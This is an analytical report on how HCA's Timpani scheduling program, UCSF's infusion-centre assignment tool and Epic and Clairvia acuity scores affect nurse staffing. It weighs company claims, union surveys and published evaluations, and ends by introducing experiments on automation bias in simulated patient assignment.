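Timpani, HCA's scheduling program, combines a forecast of how busy each unit will be with a profile of every nurse. Two HCA managers described it in June 2023 at a customer event run by Palantir, the data-analysis company that helped to build it. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the profile covers each nurse's scheduling preferences and the roles they can perform. HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025) lists scheduling rules as another input. The program runs through millions of scenarios to find a schedule with a suitable mix of experience and licences on each shift. MEDITECH's *HCA Healthcare’s Michael Schlosser, MD, Senior VP of Care Transformation and Innovation*, a webinar summary from the company that supplies HCA's electronic records, also includes cost data among the inputs.

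Timpani forecasts staffing needs 30 days ahead, according to the Mexican newspaper El Financiero. It produces a schedule for the whole unit, which a nurse leader reviews. Nurses can use a phone app to ask for changes, swap shifts or pick up extra ones. None of these accounts describes Timpani assigning individual patients to nurses.

Forecasting thirty days ahead is hard. In Zurich, forecasts made only three days ahead were off by 21 per cent on average. Over a month, both a program and a manager who writes the schedule by hand have little to go on except past averages. HCA praises its forecasting algorithms but gives no error figures in any of these accounts.

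It also lists the inputs without their weights. MEDITECH says the ideal schedule balances costs, patient demand and staff requests, but two hospitals could run the same software with different weights and have very different staffing.

The union National Nurses United treats Timpani as a Palantir product, but HCA told El Financiero that Palantir supplied a software development platform and engineers, while HCA's own clinical and nursing leaders directed the design. If so, HCA chose Timpani's rules, and ending the contract with Palantir wouldn't necessarily change them.

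### From nine hospitals to more than 130

HCA launched Timpani at nine sites in 2023. By April 2025 about 7,000 staff were using it every day, and the company expected to pass 100 sites by the end of that year. Justice's undated article for the American Medical Association, *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care*, gives a figure of nearly 80 hospitals, which may be from earlier in the rollout or counted differently. Michael Schlosser, the executive in charge, said in *AI at Scale* (2026), a podcast from the health policy organisation KFF, that the total was 130 by May 2026, or about two-thirds of HCA's hospitals. In November HCA put the total at more than 130.

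Schlosser also called Timpani "a little bit of a cautionary tale". He said HCA had underestimated how personal scheduling was. Nurse leaders had relationships with their teams and had made various arrangements since the pandemic to keep people from leaving, but the program's rules didn't include those arrangements. Many leaders therefore edited the schedules to be more like the ones they would have written themselves, so HCA lost some of the time savings and some of the benefit of spreading staff more evenly.

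Schlosser describes this as a matter of getting people to accept change, but the edits may also have corrected mistakes. A manager who knows that a nurse can't work Thursdays because of her mother's dialysis has information that the program lacks, and overruling the program may keep that nurse in the job. To tell useful edits from habitual ones, HCA would have to compare outcomes under edited and unedited schedules, such as how many shifts were short-staffed and how many nurses resigned.

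### Time saved and requests granted

At the 2023 event, HCA's managers said that Timpani had cut the time needed to write a schedule from 10–20 hours a month to one hour. *HCA Healthcare's strategic approach to scaling artificial intelligence*, a June 2026 journal article by Schlosser, describes an AI tool used in more than 1,000 nursing departments, almost certainly Timpani. According to the abstract, the tool cut scheduling at one site to two or three hours per cycle. If a cycle lasts about a month, that is two or three times the managers' figure, though still a large saving. Managers' edits to the schedule might explain the difference.

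The company reported in a 2025 article that nursing leaders had saved "hundreds of hours" since the launch, which is surprisingly little. If nine hospitals each had five managers who saved nine hours a month, they would save more than 400 hours in the first month. Either the company's total is very cautious or the typical saving was much smaller than the managers claimed in 2023.

A very short scheduling time also limits how much a manager can check. Suppose a unit has 40 nurses who each work 13 shifts in 30 days, for a total of 520. A manager who reviews them in an hour has about seven seconds for each shift. She could spot an empty night shift, especially if the program flagged it, but she couldn't consider whether every nurse had a reasonable month. Managers used to notice such problems during part of the time that HCA counts as saved.

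HCA has used its other main figure, 98 per cent, for two different measures. In the 2025 article and the MEDITECH summary, it is the share of requested days off that nurses got. In its reply to critics in November 2026, HCA said that nurses get 98 per cent of their shift preferences, across millions of shifts a year. Preferences can include much more than days off. Suppose a nurse asks for one Tuesday off and would also like to avoid nights. A schedule with the Tuesday off and 13 night shifts would score 100 per cent on the first measure without meeting the preference she probably cares about more.

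Requests for days off are also fairly easy to meet. A nurse who works 13 days out of 30 has 17 free, so a random schedule would grant a request for any one day 57 per cent of the time. Managers scheduling by hand presumably did far better, but HCA gives no figure for the period before Timpani, so we can't tell whether the 98 per cent is an improvement.

Even if the figure is right, there could still be many complaints. If 50,000 nurses each made two requests a month, a 2 per cent refusal rate would mean 24,000 refusals a year. These could be spread across many nurses or fall repeatedly on the same people, such as the only nurses on a unit with a particular skill.

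### What nurses say went wrong

Wells and Park (2026) collected nurses' experiences of Timpani and other AI tools in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre. Between April and June they held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses from six states, followed by a workshop for about 60 nurses in September. All the participants belonged to National Nurses United. El Financiero reports that nurses said Timpani had made them work six shifts in a row and had not given them days off they requested. They also said it had left one intensive care shift badly short of staff.

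HCA replied that comments from 16 people with ties to a union were not a reasonable way to measure the tool's impact. Wells and Park acknowledge that they can't tell how common these experiences are, or whether they differ between for-profit, non-profit and public hospitals. The groups also discussed several tools, so fewer than 16 people may have described Timpani. But even rare failures can matter, and one accurate account of six shifts in a row is enough to show that the system allows it. HCA has the schedules needed to check such an account.

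A scheduling program can rule out six shifts in a row with one constraint, which limits every nurse to five shifts in any six consecutive days. If Timpani's schedules do contain runs of six or more, HCA may allow them. The program may also penalize long runs rather than forbid them, in which case it will schedule one when the alternative is an empty shift. It may apply the limit to each schedule separately, so that a nurse can work the last three days of one period and the first three of the next without breaking the rule. Or the nurse may have swapped into the sixth shift after the program had finished. HCA could fix the first three by changing the program's rules, but the last would need a check on swaps.

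The complaint about partial shifts came from a protest in Tampa on 2 December 2026. WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026) quotes Amanda Hollingshead, a nurse in an HCA emergency department in Florida. She said that her department started with fewer staff after Timpani arrived, and that the program then created partial shifts for agency nurses to pick up. She said some of these shifts covered hours when the department didn't need extra staff and left gaps when it was busy. Patients waited longer, she said, and blood tests, medicines and assessments were late.

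This could happen even if the daily total looks right. Suppose, as an invented example, that a department needs three nurses from 7 to 11 in the morning and five from 11 until 7 in the evening, a total of 52 nursing hours. Four nurses on twelve-hour shifts and an agency nurse working from 7 to 11 would provide exactly 52 hours, but the department would have two nurses too many in the morning and one too few for the eight busier hours that follow. Three full shifts and two partial ones from 11 to 7 would match the need exactly. Partial shifts can therefore be a good idea, provided the program plans by the hour and someone is willing to work the hours that are hard to fill.

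The union also surveyed 256 nurses who use Timpani and, according to WUSF, found that the software made nurses more likely to work on understaffed shifts or without the right mix of skills. A survey can show that nurses believe this, but confirming it would require staffing records from before and after the change. WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* puts the union's membership at HCA at more than 10,000 nurses in 20 facilities, so the survey covered at most 2.6 per cent of them. That could be enough if the union chose them at random, but if it invited everyone and those with a grievance answered, the results would exaggerate the problem.

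Both sides also have something to gain. The union was starting contract negotiations at 18 of the 20 facilities when it held the protest, and its wider campaign against Palantir concerns the company's work for American immigration authorities. HCA is defending a system it has spent years extending to most of its hospitals, and many of the favourable figures come from the people who built it. Palantir did not comment on the Tampa protest. It had earlier called the union's claims baseless and said that its software improves hospital operations, gets patients into beds sooner and prevents deaths. In KALW's *Nurses rally in San Francisco against Palantir’s work with ICE* (2026), it answered the union's charge that it uses patients' data for surveillance by saying that it never shares data between customers. Its general claims about the software and its reply about data don't answer Hollingshead's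 complaint about gaps in a particular department.

Timpani's effects are hard to separate from those of HCA's staffing budget. Schlosser describes the program as deploying the team a unit already has. If a hospital employs too few nurses, no schedule can fill every gap, and nurses may blame the software because it produces the schedule. But if managers used to put a fifth nurse on a shift out of caution and Timpani schedules four, the software has reduced staffing. The nurses in Wells and Park's study feared that hospitals would use Timpani in this way, to cut labour costs and run with fewer staff.

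The disagreement partly reflects different views of why nurses are scarce. HCA presents Timpani as a response to an industry-wide shortage. Wells and Park deny that there is a shortage, since the United States has more than seven million licensed nurses, and blame cost-cutting by hospitals. The number of licences doesn't show who is right, because it includes people who have retired or don't want hospital work at the current pay and workload. To assess Timpani, it would be more useful to compare the number of nurses each HCA unit budgeted for, the number it employed and the number the program scheduled, before and after the switch.

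Nurses also worry about what else HCA might do with the data. Marissa Lee, a nurse and union president, told WGCU that the app was "incorrectly disciplining nurses", though the article gives no details of a case. HCA's 2025 article describes plans to use Timpani to identify and praise nurses who pick up extra shifts or help on other units, but the same records would also show which nurses don't.

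### Who can change a Timpani schedule

A psychiatric nurse in Missouri, whom Wells and Park call Luke, said that nobody at his facility can change the schedules the system publishes. He said they are controlled by a team in Nashville, where HCA has its headquarters, and that staff can contact the team only through the Timpani app. National Nurses United's *NNU nurses to participate in nationwide protests against Palantir* had similarly claimed in August 2026 that Timpani replaced local managers with "an anonymous office in Nashville". In response to Luke's account, HCA said that nurse leaders in its hospitals can change or override schedules when patients' care requires it.

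Wells and Park open with Susan, a fictional nurse based on real nurses' experiences, who spends a week looking for someone who can override the scheduling system and then works a shift she had asked not to work. Because Susan is a composite, her story doesn't count as a second case alongside Luke's.

There is good evidence that some local leaders could edit schedules at some point. Schlosser had complained about their edits only six months earlier, and in HCA's 2025 article a director at a Tennessee hospital describes reviewing schedules to reassure her team about machine errors. But neither account concerns Luke's facility, and HCA's statement and his could both be accurate in several ways. Leaders may be able to edit a draft but not a published schedule. A director may have permission to edit while the charge nurses Luke works with do not. HCA's statement also refers to patients' needs,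 which might not cover a nurse who wants a change because she is exhausted or has a childcare problem. HCA may also have restricted editing after finding that it reduced the savings, though no public evidence shows this.

A manager may also be allowed to make changes but feel unable to make them. HCA tracks how widely staff adopt its tools and how much value the tools produce. If a manager's superiors treat every edit as a failure to adopt the system, she will make fewer edits, including some that would have helped.

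HCA's records could settle most of this. Each hospital's permission settings would show which job titles could change a schedule, before and after publication, and on what dates. The change log would show who did so. If leaders at Luke's facility regularly changed published shifts in the log, he would be wrong about what they could do, though perhaps right that nobody had told him. If every change came from an account in Nashville, he would be right. The messages in the app would show how many change requests the Nashville team received, how long it took to answer and how often it refused. HCA would also need to show whether it sets managers a target for leaving schedules unchanged.

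Luke spoke under a pseudonym, so an outside investigator would need his agreement to find the right records. HCA could instead publish the settings and the number of local changes for all 130 hospitals, which would protect him and give a much better answer than one nurse's account or one company statement.

### The charge nurse's decision at UCSF

UCSF's infusion centres had used iQueue, a scheduling product from LeanTaaS, for years when nurses complained that some of them had heavier workloads than others. iQueue spreads patients' appointments over the day. This is useful because many patients want to come straight from a doctor's appointment and be home before the evening traffic, so demand peaks between about 10 a.m. and 3 p.m. But spreading out appointments doesn't ensure that patients are divided fairly among nurses, and UCSF worked with LeanTaaS on another tool for that.

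TechTarget's *Using AI to balance nursing workloads in infusion centers* describes UCSF's program for assigning patients to nurses, mainly through an interview with Marisa Quinn, UCSF's director of nursing for infusion services. The program combines each nurse's shift and unit, taken from the staffing system, with data on patient flow and capacity. A charge nurse can ask it to assign all the day's patients or just to suggest a nurse for the next one, and she can accept or reject each suggestion. If a patient reacts badly to a drug and needs more attention, she can override the program's suggestion and use its display of the other nurses' work to find someone who can help.

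Overriding a suggestion is much easier at UCSF than at HCA. The charge nurse is in the centre during the work, can find out at once whether a suggestion makes sense, and can reject it without anyone's permission. An HCA schedule covers a month and dozens of people, so giving one nurse a Saturday off means finding another to work it. Individual nurses can't each have a veto, but someone who knows the unit can have the authority to change the schedule, and a nurse with a problem can know who that person is.

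The staff originally asked for a tool that showed acuity. Quinn told them UCSF could look into one, but suggested starting with the assignment tool, which it had the chance to develop with LeanTaaS. She says she hadn't found an acuity tool with good evidence behind it, and the patient who looks easiest beforehand often turns out to be the most work. Her doubts about acuity scores are reasonable, but they also apply to the assignment tool, which balances expected work and can't allow for a patient who unexpectedly needs twice as much.

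The department's leaders evaluated the pilot themselves, using measurements from the tool and surveys of nurses before and after its introduction. TechTarget reports better workload balance and productivity, and Quinn said 75 per cent of nurses had better-paced assignments afterwards. She also credits the tool with reducing burnout and increasing job satisfaction. She says the aim was never to save money, which may have made it easier to win the nurses' trust.

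The article doesn't give the number of nurses who answered. If it was 20, 15 of them reported better pacing, and a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 51 to 91 per cent. Some might also have answered favourably because their managers had introduced the tool and were asking about it. The measurements of workload balance have a different weakness, because a program that spreads work evenly according to its own estimates will show an improvement when judged by those estimates. An independent check would compare the nurses' actual workloads, perhaps by timing their care or recording how many worked through their breaks.

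UCSF also held weekly meetings with staff during the rollout, so the tool may not account for all of the improvement in pacing. The survey also doesn't cover patients. An evaluation could measure how long they waited for a nurse after arriving, how often infusions started late, and how quickly someone responded to a reaction. Quinn says that staff follow most of the program's suggestions, but this could be because the suggestions are good or because charge nurses are too busy to look for better ones.

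### Before-and-after studies of similar systems

Wells told El Financiero that independent research on these tools is scarce. The wider literature is also small. *Digital Innovations in Nursing Workforce Management*, a 2026 review, includes 14 primary studies. Machine learning was the most common technique in these studies, mainly for forecasting demand and staffing.

One study comes fairly close to testing Timpani's main function. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling program introduced for 156 nurses in eight departments of a Taiwanese teaching hospital. It compares six months of manual schedules in 2023 with the following six months, when managers used the program. The hospital specified the minimum number of nurses for each shift, and the program looked for a schedule that met those minimums, never gave anyone more than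 five shifts in six days, and balanced fairness, preferences and skills. Each nurse could see an explanation of how the program had assessed her capacity for work.

| Measure | Manual schedules | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling time per month | 32 hours | 6 hours |
| Error rate | 18.3% | 4.8% |
| Nurses' satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Share of night shifts worked by novices, who were 27% of nurses | 42% | 27% |

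The fall in scheduling time is large and of the same kind HCA claims, which makes it more believable that such programs save managers' time. By the third month, 148 of the 156 nurses had adopted the system. About half of them regularly looked at the explanations, and those who did tended to be more satisfied. The explanations may not have caused the satisfaction, since nurses who liked the system may have been more willing to read them.

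Shia and colleagues designed the program they evaluated, so the study isn't independent. All eight departments switched at the same time, which leaves no comparison group if something else changed in July. Shia and colleagues argue that effects this large and consistent across departments are unlikely to have another cause. This is persuasive for scheduling time but less so for satisfaction, because nurses knew they were taking part in an effort to treat them more fairly.

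The published counts behind the fairness results are also odd. Novices had exactly 69 shifts in each of four categories (nights, weekends, overtime and consecutive nights) before the change, and exactly 49 in each afterwards. The counts include only 164 night shifts in the first six months, but eight departments with just one nurse each on duty at night would have filled 1,448. The counts therefore can't cover every night shift, and someone should check the improvement against the full rosters.

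Most importantly for patients, none of the study's listed outcomes measures their care. The program's predictive model estimated how much work each nurse could take on, not how much nursing the patients would need. If the minimum staffing levels a hospital supplied were too low, it could match all of these results and still have too few nurses on its wards.

Other studies are less similar to the HCA case. Gilad, Farbstein-Aljanati and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Constraint-Optimization Scheduler to Optimize On-Call Schedule Equity*, compared two years of night-call rosters for trainee paediatricians at an Israeli hospital. An older program produced the first year's rosters, so the study compares two kinds of software rather than software with a manager. The emergency department pilot by Hu and colleagues did measure patients' waits, but its designers evaluated it themselves,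 at one site, and it dealt with shift staffing rather than monthly schedules.

HCA is unusually well placed to produce better evidence. Its hospitals adopted Timpani in waves over about three years, so independent researchers could compare changes at hospitals that had just switched with changes over the same months at those that hadn't yet switched. This would account for winter illness, pay rises and anything else that affected the whole company. They could count understaffed shifts, runs of six shifts, refused requests, resignations, waiting times and deaths, all of which should show up in some form in HCA's records.

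HCA has taken part in large trials of infection control, and its chief clinical officer, Michael Cuffe, told Justice that it tests ideas in 10 or 15 hospitals before extending them. He said it looks for "absolute statistical certainty" of a benefit to the quality of patient care. For Timpani, HCA has publicly reported on managers' time and nurses' requests, but it has not reported a comparison of care in hospitals with and without the program. If it allowed one, the researchers would have to find out how it chose which hospitals went first. If it began with well-staffed hospitals and enthusiastic managers, the early results would make the program look better than it is.

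## What nurses report about computed acuity scores

UCSF's nurses had asked for a tool that showed acuity, but their director said she hadn't found one with good evidence behind it. Many other American hospitals use tools that compute acuity scores from the electronic record. Nurses who work with these scores often complain that the scores are too low and leave their wards understaffed.

### How Epic and Clairvia compute a score

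Epic, one of the largest suppliers of electronic health records, uses a points system. According to *Evaluation of Electronic Health Record–Generated Work Intensity Scores and Nurse Perceptions* (Womack, Warren and colleagues, 2021), its rules cover medicines, wounds, drains, help with daily activities, admissions and much else. The software uses orders and nurses' notes to work out how often each task is due. The resulting score has no unit or maximum. A hospital can change the rules to suit its wards, but it may have to do extra work to keep those changes whenever it upgrades the software.

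Clairvia, from Epic's competitor Oracle Health, measures how far a patient is from normal health. It sorts charted data into areas from the Nursing Outcomes Classification, which Clairvia's *Outcomes Driven Acuity for Admins* credits to the University of Iowa. Children's Minnesota's *Clairvia* (2021), a guide for charge nurses, lists 16 areas and says the software compares each patient with a healthy child outside hospital. The software scores each area from 1 (abnormal) to 5 (normal) and the patient's overall acuity from 1 to 12, according to Northern Light Health's *Patient Assessment Acuity Audits* (2025).

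How sick a patient is gives only a rough guide to how much nursing time they need. A child with newly diagnosed diabetes may have nearly normal observations by the second day, while the nurse spends hours teaching the parents to give insulin.

### The union's survey of 2024

National Nurses United surveyed its members between 18 January and 4 March 2024 and received more than 2,300 responses. Half said their employer used software to determine acuity from the record and predict the hours of care a patient would need. Of those nurses, 69 per cent (about 800 people, or a third of all respondents) said the computed score didn't match their own assessment.

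The union published no figure for how many nurses could change an acuity score, but two other figures from its survey are easy to mistake for one. The 29 per cent of nurses who could not change software-generated assessments were describing tools that use images and sound, for example to assess pain or wounds. The 40 per cent who could not modify a score were describing predictions of a patient's outcome, complications or readiness for discharge. *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024), in the union's magazine, could mislead readers because it gives the 29 per cent immediately after the acuity figures, without mentioning images or sound. Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare* describes both figures correctly.

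The 69 per cent figure also doesn't distinguish a nurse who disagrees with one score a month from one who disagrees with most of them, or show whether the scores were too low or too high. Cathy Kennedy, a vice-president of the union who worked at Kaiser Permanente in Roseville, California, said that the scores understate patients' needs every day on unit after unit. The survey figure is consistent with her account, but it would be equally consistent with errors in both directions.

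Roughly 1 per cent of the union's 225,000 or so members answered, and its announcement doesn't explain how it found them. Nurses with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The union had also opposed such software for years. In *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), Kennedy traces the union's concerns to the early 2000s, when Kaiser introduced electronic records with Epic.

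### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Newer surveys mostly ask about AI in general. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports on 202 nurses whom Black Book Research polled in August 2026. Of these nurses, 59 per cent used staffing and acuity algorithms. Only 38 per cent felt safe overriding AI, and 56 per cent said that managers treated its output as objective even when context was missing. Just over half had changed when they charted or the order in which they gave care to avoid a negative flag. When nurses chart at a different time to satisfy one program, they also change the data available to other programs, including the acuity tool.

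Even if Black Book had chosen its nurses at random, a sample of 202 would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The override figure covers every kind of AI, so it can't fill the gap in the union's survey.

Nurses are more hopeful about AI's potential than these answers might suggest. In a 2026 survey of more than 500 American nurses, reported in McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, over 80 per cent thought AI could help improve care at least somewhat, though the accuracy of its output was their most common concern, at 33 per cent. TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest* reports that 42 per cent of the 692 nurses in an Elsevier survey considered AI tools trustworthy. *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* reports that 53 per cent of nurses who used AI trusted it for patient care, compared with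 12 per cent of those who didn't. Using the tools may increase trust, or nurses who already trust them may be more willing to use them.

None of these surveys gives a newer figure for how often acuity scores match nurses' judgement, and the last article still cites the union's 69 per cent. Some respondents may not have been thinking of acuity scores when asked about "AI". Womack and colleagues describe Epic's tool as adding up points under set rules. Wells and Park left similar, older scoring tools out of their inventory of AI, and nurses might not count them as AI either.

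### Care that earns no credit

The nurses Hwang interviewed gave examples of work that the scores miss. Kaiser nurses said Epic gave too little credit for continuous bladder irrigation, in which fluid runs through a catheter to flush the bladder, and for infusions of immunoglobulin, a preparation of antibodies. Both require a nurse to keep returning to the room. Deb Quinto Capistrano, a Kaiser nurse in San Francisco, said she teaches patients from admission onwards but gets points for education only once discharge is under way.

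Craig Cedotal, who treats children with cancer at Kaiser's Oakland hospital, described spending hours preparing chemotherapy and double-checking it with a second nurse before the child arrives. A rule that adds points for patients already on the ward can't easily account for this work. He called the score "more a snapshot of what we've done" than a measure of what the ward needs.

Kaiser disagrees that credit is missing. Kaiser Permanente's *KP-CNA Bargaining Update #8*, published during contract talks with the California Nurses Association, said that Epic's system "gives full credit for caregiver activities". It also said that the system would spare nurses from charting the same thing twice, and that the old one rested on studies of nurses' work from nearly 50 years earlier. Kaiser Permanente's later *KP-CNA Bargaining Update #15* says that Epic "accurately reflects the care provided". This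 defense is close to Cedotal's complaint, because a short-staffed ward provides less care than its patients need.

In a survey by a Massachusetts nurses' union, 74 per cent of nurses said they had too little time for patient education and discharge planning (Massachusetts Nurses Association, *Mass Nurses Warn of Declining Patient Care Quality, Unsafe Staffing*, 2026). The survey was not about acuity software.

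### Late charting

Hwang reports that the software reads the chart every four to five hours and uses it to predict staffing for the next shift, whether or not nurses have caught up with their charting. Kennedy describes a "vicious cycle" of low scores and late charting. *California nurses protest 'untested' AI as it proliferates in health care* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024) includes a nurse's similar complaint about the next shift. These accounts, from people who say they work in such a loop, match the charting loop in the earlier mathematical example.

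Hospitals' instructions confirm that timing matters, though the effect is more complicated than a missing entry lowering the score. At Northern Light, Clairvia imports charted data every four hours, including at 12.30, 4.30 and 8.30 pm. Suppose a patient deteriorates at 1 pm and the nurse can't chart it until 5 pm. The entry is half an hour too late for the 4.30 import, so Clairvia doesn't receive it until 8.30, after the 7 pm shift change.

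If there is no new entry, however, Clairvia looks back up to 24 hours for an older one, according to Northern Light Health's *ClinDoc Assessment by Patient Report*. A stable patient whose nurse is behind with charting therefore keeps roughly the same score. Late charting should do the most damage for patients who have just arrived, because they have no earlier entries, and for those who are getting worse. It would make a recovering patient's score too high. The loop is probably weaker in Clairvia than in a program that only counts recent entries, but looking back would give less protection to a ward with many admissions.

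The way a nurse charts can also affect the score. Northern Light tells its auditors to consider whether a nurse typed a comment instead of choosing from a menu, or whether the menu lacked a suitable choice. A careful written description of a difficult patient might therefore add nothing to the score.

### Spare hours for patients who haven't arrived

Allysha Shin works in a neurological intensive care unit at Keck Medicine of USC in Los Angeles, which can take six to eight admissions in a shift. She told Hwang that after the hospital switched to Clairvia, it cut the hours of resource nurses, who are available to help colleagues. Managers said measured demand didn't justify those hours and that they would staff only for the patients present at the time.

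Her complaint would stand even if every score were exactly right, because six admissions could take up nearly all of one nurse's shift, and the unit's scores don't include that work when the shift starts. An acuity score can't determine whether a spare nurse is worth paying for, because that depends on how the hospital weighs a shortage against a surplus.

Hospitals using Clairvia can account for these patients. At Children's Minnesota, charge nurses can enter placeholders for expected arrivals. They can also record that a patient needs one-to-one care, which adds eight hours of staff time in the guide's example. That hospital used a staffing matrix to set the number of nurses on each shift, and charge nurses considered the acuity score as one of several factors when assigning patients. The cut at Keck may therefore have come from managers' decisions about how to use the software.

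### A score of 240

Michael Kennedy, an intensive care nurse in San Diego and a member of the same union, told Coda journalist Isobel Cockerell that his hospital changed its acuity system in 2018. Before the change, nurses filled in a questionnaire that asked, for example, how many medicines a patient needed and whether any were given by drip. The answers placed each patient in a low, medium or high category, and the mix of categories determined staffing. The hospital replaced the questionnaire with an Epic program that used data from the chart to produce a number, such as 240. Kennedy said that nobody had told nurses what 240 meant or where "high" began.

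Womack and colleagues' figures show that such a number means little by itself. They added up the Epic scores of each nurse's patients on six units of another hospital, also in 2018. The average total was 96 on the labour ward, 328 in medical intensive care and 554 on an adult acute ward. On each of these units, more than 90 per cent of nurses' ratings described the assignment as appropriate. A total of 240 would have been exceptionally high on the labour ward and exceptionally low on the adult ward. A nurse on the adult ward is very unlikely to have been doing almost six times as much work as one on the labour ward, so a point can't have represented the same amount of nursing time on both.

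This makes it harder for a nurse to ask for help. Under the old system, she could tell a manager that she had two patients in the high category and that the unit's rule called for more staff. With a score of 240, she first has to find out whether that is high for her unit and what staffing should follow. If she thinks the score is too low, she also needs to know which tasks earned points to show that something is missing. She has only her opinion to set against the manager's number, and some managers in Allen and colleagues' study dismissed such opinions as anecdote.

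The old questionnaire wasn't necessarily more accurate, since nurses supplied the answers and could have exaggerated them to get more staff. But a manager who suspected this could go through the questions with the nurse, and either might change their mind.

A hospital that computes a score can still use categories. Kaiser Permanente's *Enhancing care precision with EPIC Validation leadership* describes low, medium and high acuity levels in Epic. A hospital can also express the score as time. Sentara Health, an American hospital group, wrote its own program, PANT, and asked nurses how long each item of work takes, according to Healthcare IT News' *Sentara Health team creates nursing tool to more evenly distribute workload*. The team started with 150 items, according to AMSN's *medical surgical nurses play important role in new patient acuity nursing tool*. The agreed times may be wrong, but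 a nurse can report that a task the program counts as ten minutes took 40.

### What hospitals and vendors have checked

Epic responded to the complaints in Hwang's article by telling Becker's Hospital Review that nurses help design its software and that its AI had helped prevent harmful drug interactions (*‘I don’t ever trust Epic to be correct’*). Neither point concerns the accuracy of acuity scores. Kaiser said that AI doesn't replace human assessment, and Keck said that a registered nurse ultimately determines a patient's acuity. Oracle Health didn't respond.

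Womack and colleagues carried out the most careful test of Epic's scores. Over 12 weeks, they collected 2,521 ratings from 454 nurses. About four hours into a shift, the nurses rated whether their assignment was appropriate, given the number of patients and the care they required. Front-line staff couldn't see the scores, so the scores couldn't influence the ratings. Higher scores went with less favourable ratings, as they should, but the correlations were weak, ranging from −0.09 to −0.23, where −1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. On two of the six units, the relationship could easily have been due to chance.

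These correlations may make the scores look worse than they were. Three-quarters of the ratings were "strongly agree", which left little variation for any score to explain. Nurses gave their answers to colleagues, often the charge nurse who had made the assignment, and may not have wanted to admit that they were struggling. A heavy assignment can also be appropriate, such as when a nurse cares for only one very sick patient. Womack and colleagues used Epic's standard rules, before any local changes, and they suggest late charting as one possible reason for the poor fit. They conclude that the scores are useful but that interpreting them takes a nurse's judgement.

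UCLA Health has published better results for its own tool, introduced in 2021. *Nurses’ feedback drives evolution of workload acuity tool* reports that 174 of 1,467 nurse surveys about individual patients in early 2024 showed a mismatch between the nurse's view and the score. Nurses therefore agreed with the score in 88 per cent of surveys, above the hospital's target of 80 per cent but below the first year's 98 per cent. A nursing director attributes the fall to nurses noticing more work that they ought to document. In 112 reviews of mismatches, nurses and charge nurses found causes that included late or missing charting and undocumented psychosocial care, which supports two of the complaints in the union's magazine.

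The 88 per cent at UCLA and the union's 69 per cent could both be accurate, even for the same software. Suppose each score has a 12 per cent chance of a mismatch, independently of the others, and a nurse has four patients a shift. Over three shifts, she has a 78 per cent chance of seeing at least one score she disagrees with. If the union's survey had then asked her whether the scores matched her assessments, she could reasonably have said no.

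UCLA's method would also miss some serious errors. Nurses ranked their patients from most to least difficult and reported the computed scores alongside, so they knew the scores and might have deferred to them. The ranking would not reveal that every score was 20 per cent too low, because the patients would still be in the right order. A charge nurse could divide the work fairly using those scores, but a hospital that used them to decide how many nurses to send would send too few.

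Northern Light's audits mainly check the score against the chart. An auditor, preferably one who doesn't know the patient, reviews the charted data and judges what the score should be, with a target of 85 per cent agreement. If the chart doesn't reflect the patient's condition, the auditor is supposed to teach the nurse to chart better. The auditor and nurse also discuss whether the chart captures the care the patient needs, but the agreement percentage doesn't measure this. Kaiser's 2024 check relied more on nurses' knowledge of their patients. Nurses on general wards used clinical judgement to assess three of their own patients a shift, but Kaiser's account gives no results.

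None of these checks compared a score with the time nurses spent on care. Nurses' complaints don't provide that comparison either, because they come from interviews and surveys. The complaints about charting and psychosocial care are more credible than the rest because UCLA's reviewers found the same problems. Those about bladder irrigation and chemotherapy are plausible and specific, but the only evidence for them is the accounts of a few nurses in a union magazine.

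### What a study of nursing time could settle

Kim and colleagues call for measurements of nurses' actual work, including time spent on records and indirect care. Observers would test an acuity score by timing the care each patient received and comparing that time with the score.

Bladder irrigation would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could compare patients with the same score, some with irrigation and some without. If the nursing time needed by patients with the same score has a standard deviation of one hour, and irrigation adds 40 minutes that the score misses, observing 36 patients in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The same design would work for patient education before the day of discharge. For chemotherapy, observers would have to follow the nurses rather than the patients, because there is no patient on the ward during much of the preparation.

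Hospitals may be able to measure late charting without observers if the record stores both the time of care and the time of entry. A hospital could recalculate an old score with all the late entries included and compare it with the score that managers saw. Repeating this for busy and quiet shifts would provide the missing estimate of how strongly charting depends on staffing, although it would not capture care that nobody charted.

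Observers also can't time comfort or teaching that a patient needed but didn't get, so researchers would need to include well-staffed shifts or have experienced nurses independently judge what patients need as well.

Staffing and admission records would help check Shin's complaint by showing how often Keck's unit ran short of staff after it cut the resource hours. Michael Kennedy's complaint is about what happens when a nurse asks for help. His hospital could check how often managers granted requests for extra staff before and after 2018, if it also recorded the requests they refused.

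## Experiments on whether people catch bad recommendations

Keck Medicine answered its nurses' complaints by saying that a registered nurse ultimately determines a patient's acuity, and HCA and UCSF say that staff can overrule their software. These safeguards protect patients only if someone notices a bad recommendation and changes it. The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Researchers measure this bias by giving people wrong advice and counting how often they accept it.

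### The Boston labour ward

The experiment closest to patient assignment took place on a simulated labour ward. Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, tested 24 nurses and doctors, extending a 2016 version that had 17 participants. Each one played the resource nurse, the labour ward's equivalent of a charge nurse, while a program recommended a nurse and a room for each patient.

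According to *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2018), the program had learned from experts, seven resource nurses who made more than 3,000 decisions in a simulation that the researchers developed with Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital. The program learned to rank possible assignments by comparing each decision with the alternatives the nurse had passed over. This avoids having to write down an objective and choose its weights, but it means that "good" advice is advice that resembles what those seven nurses would have done.

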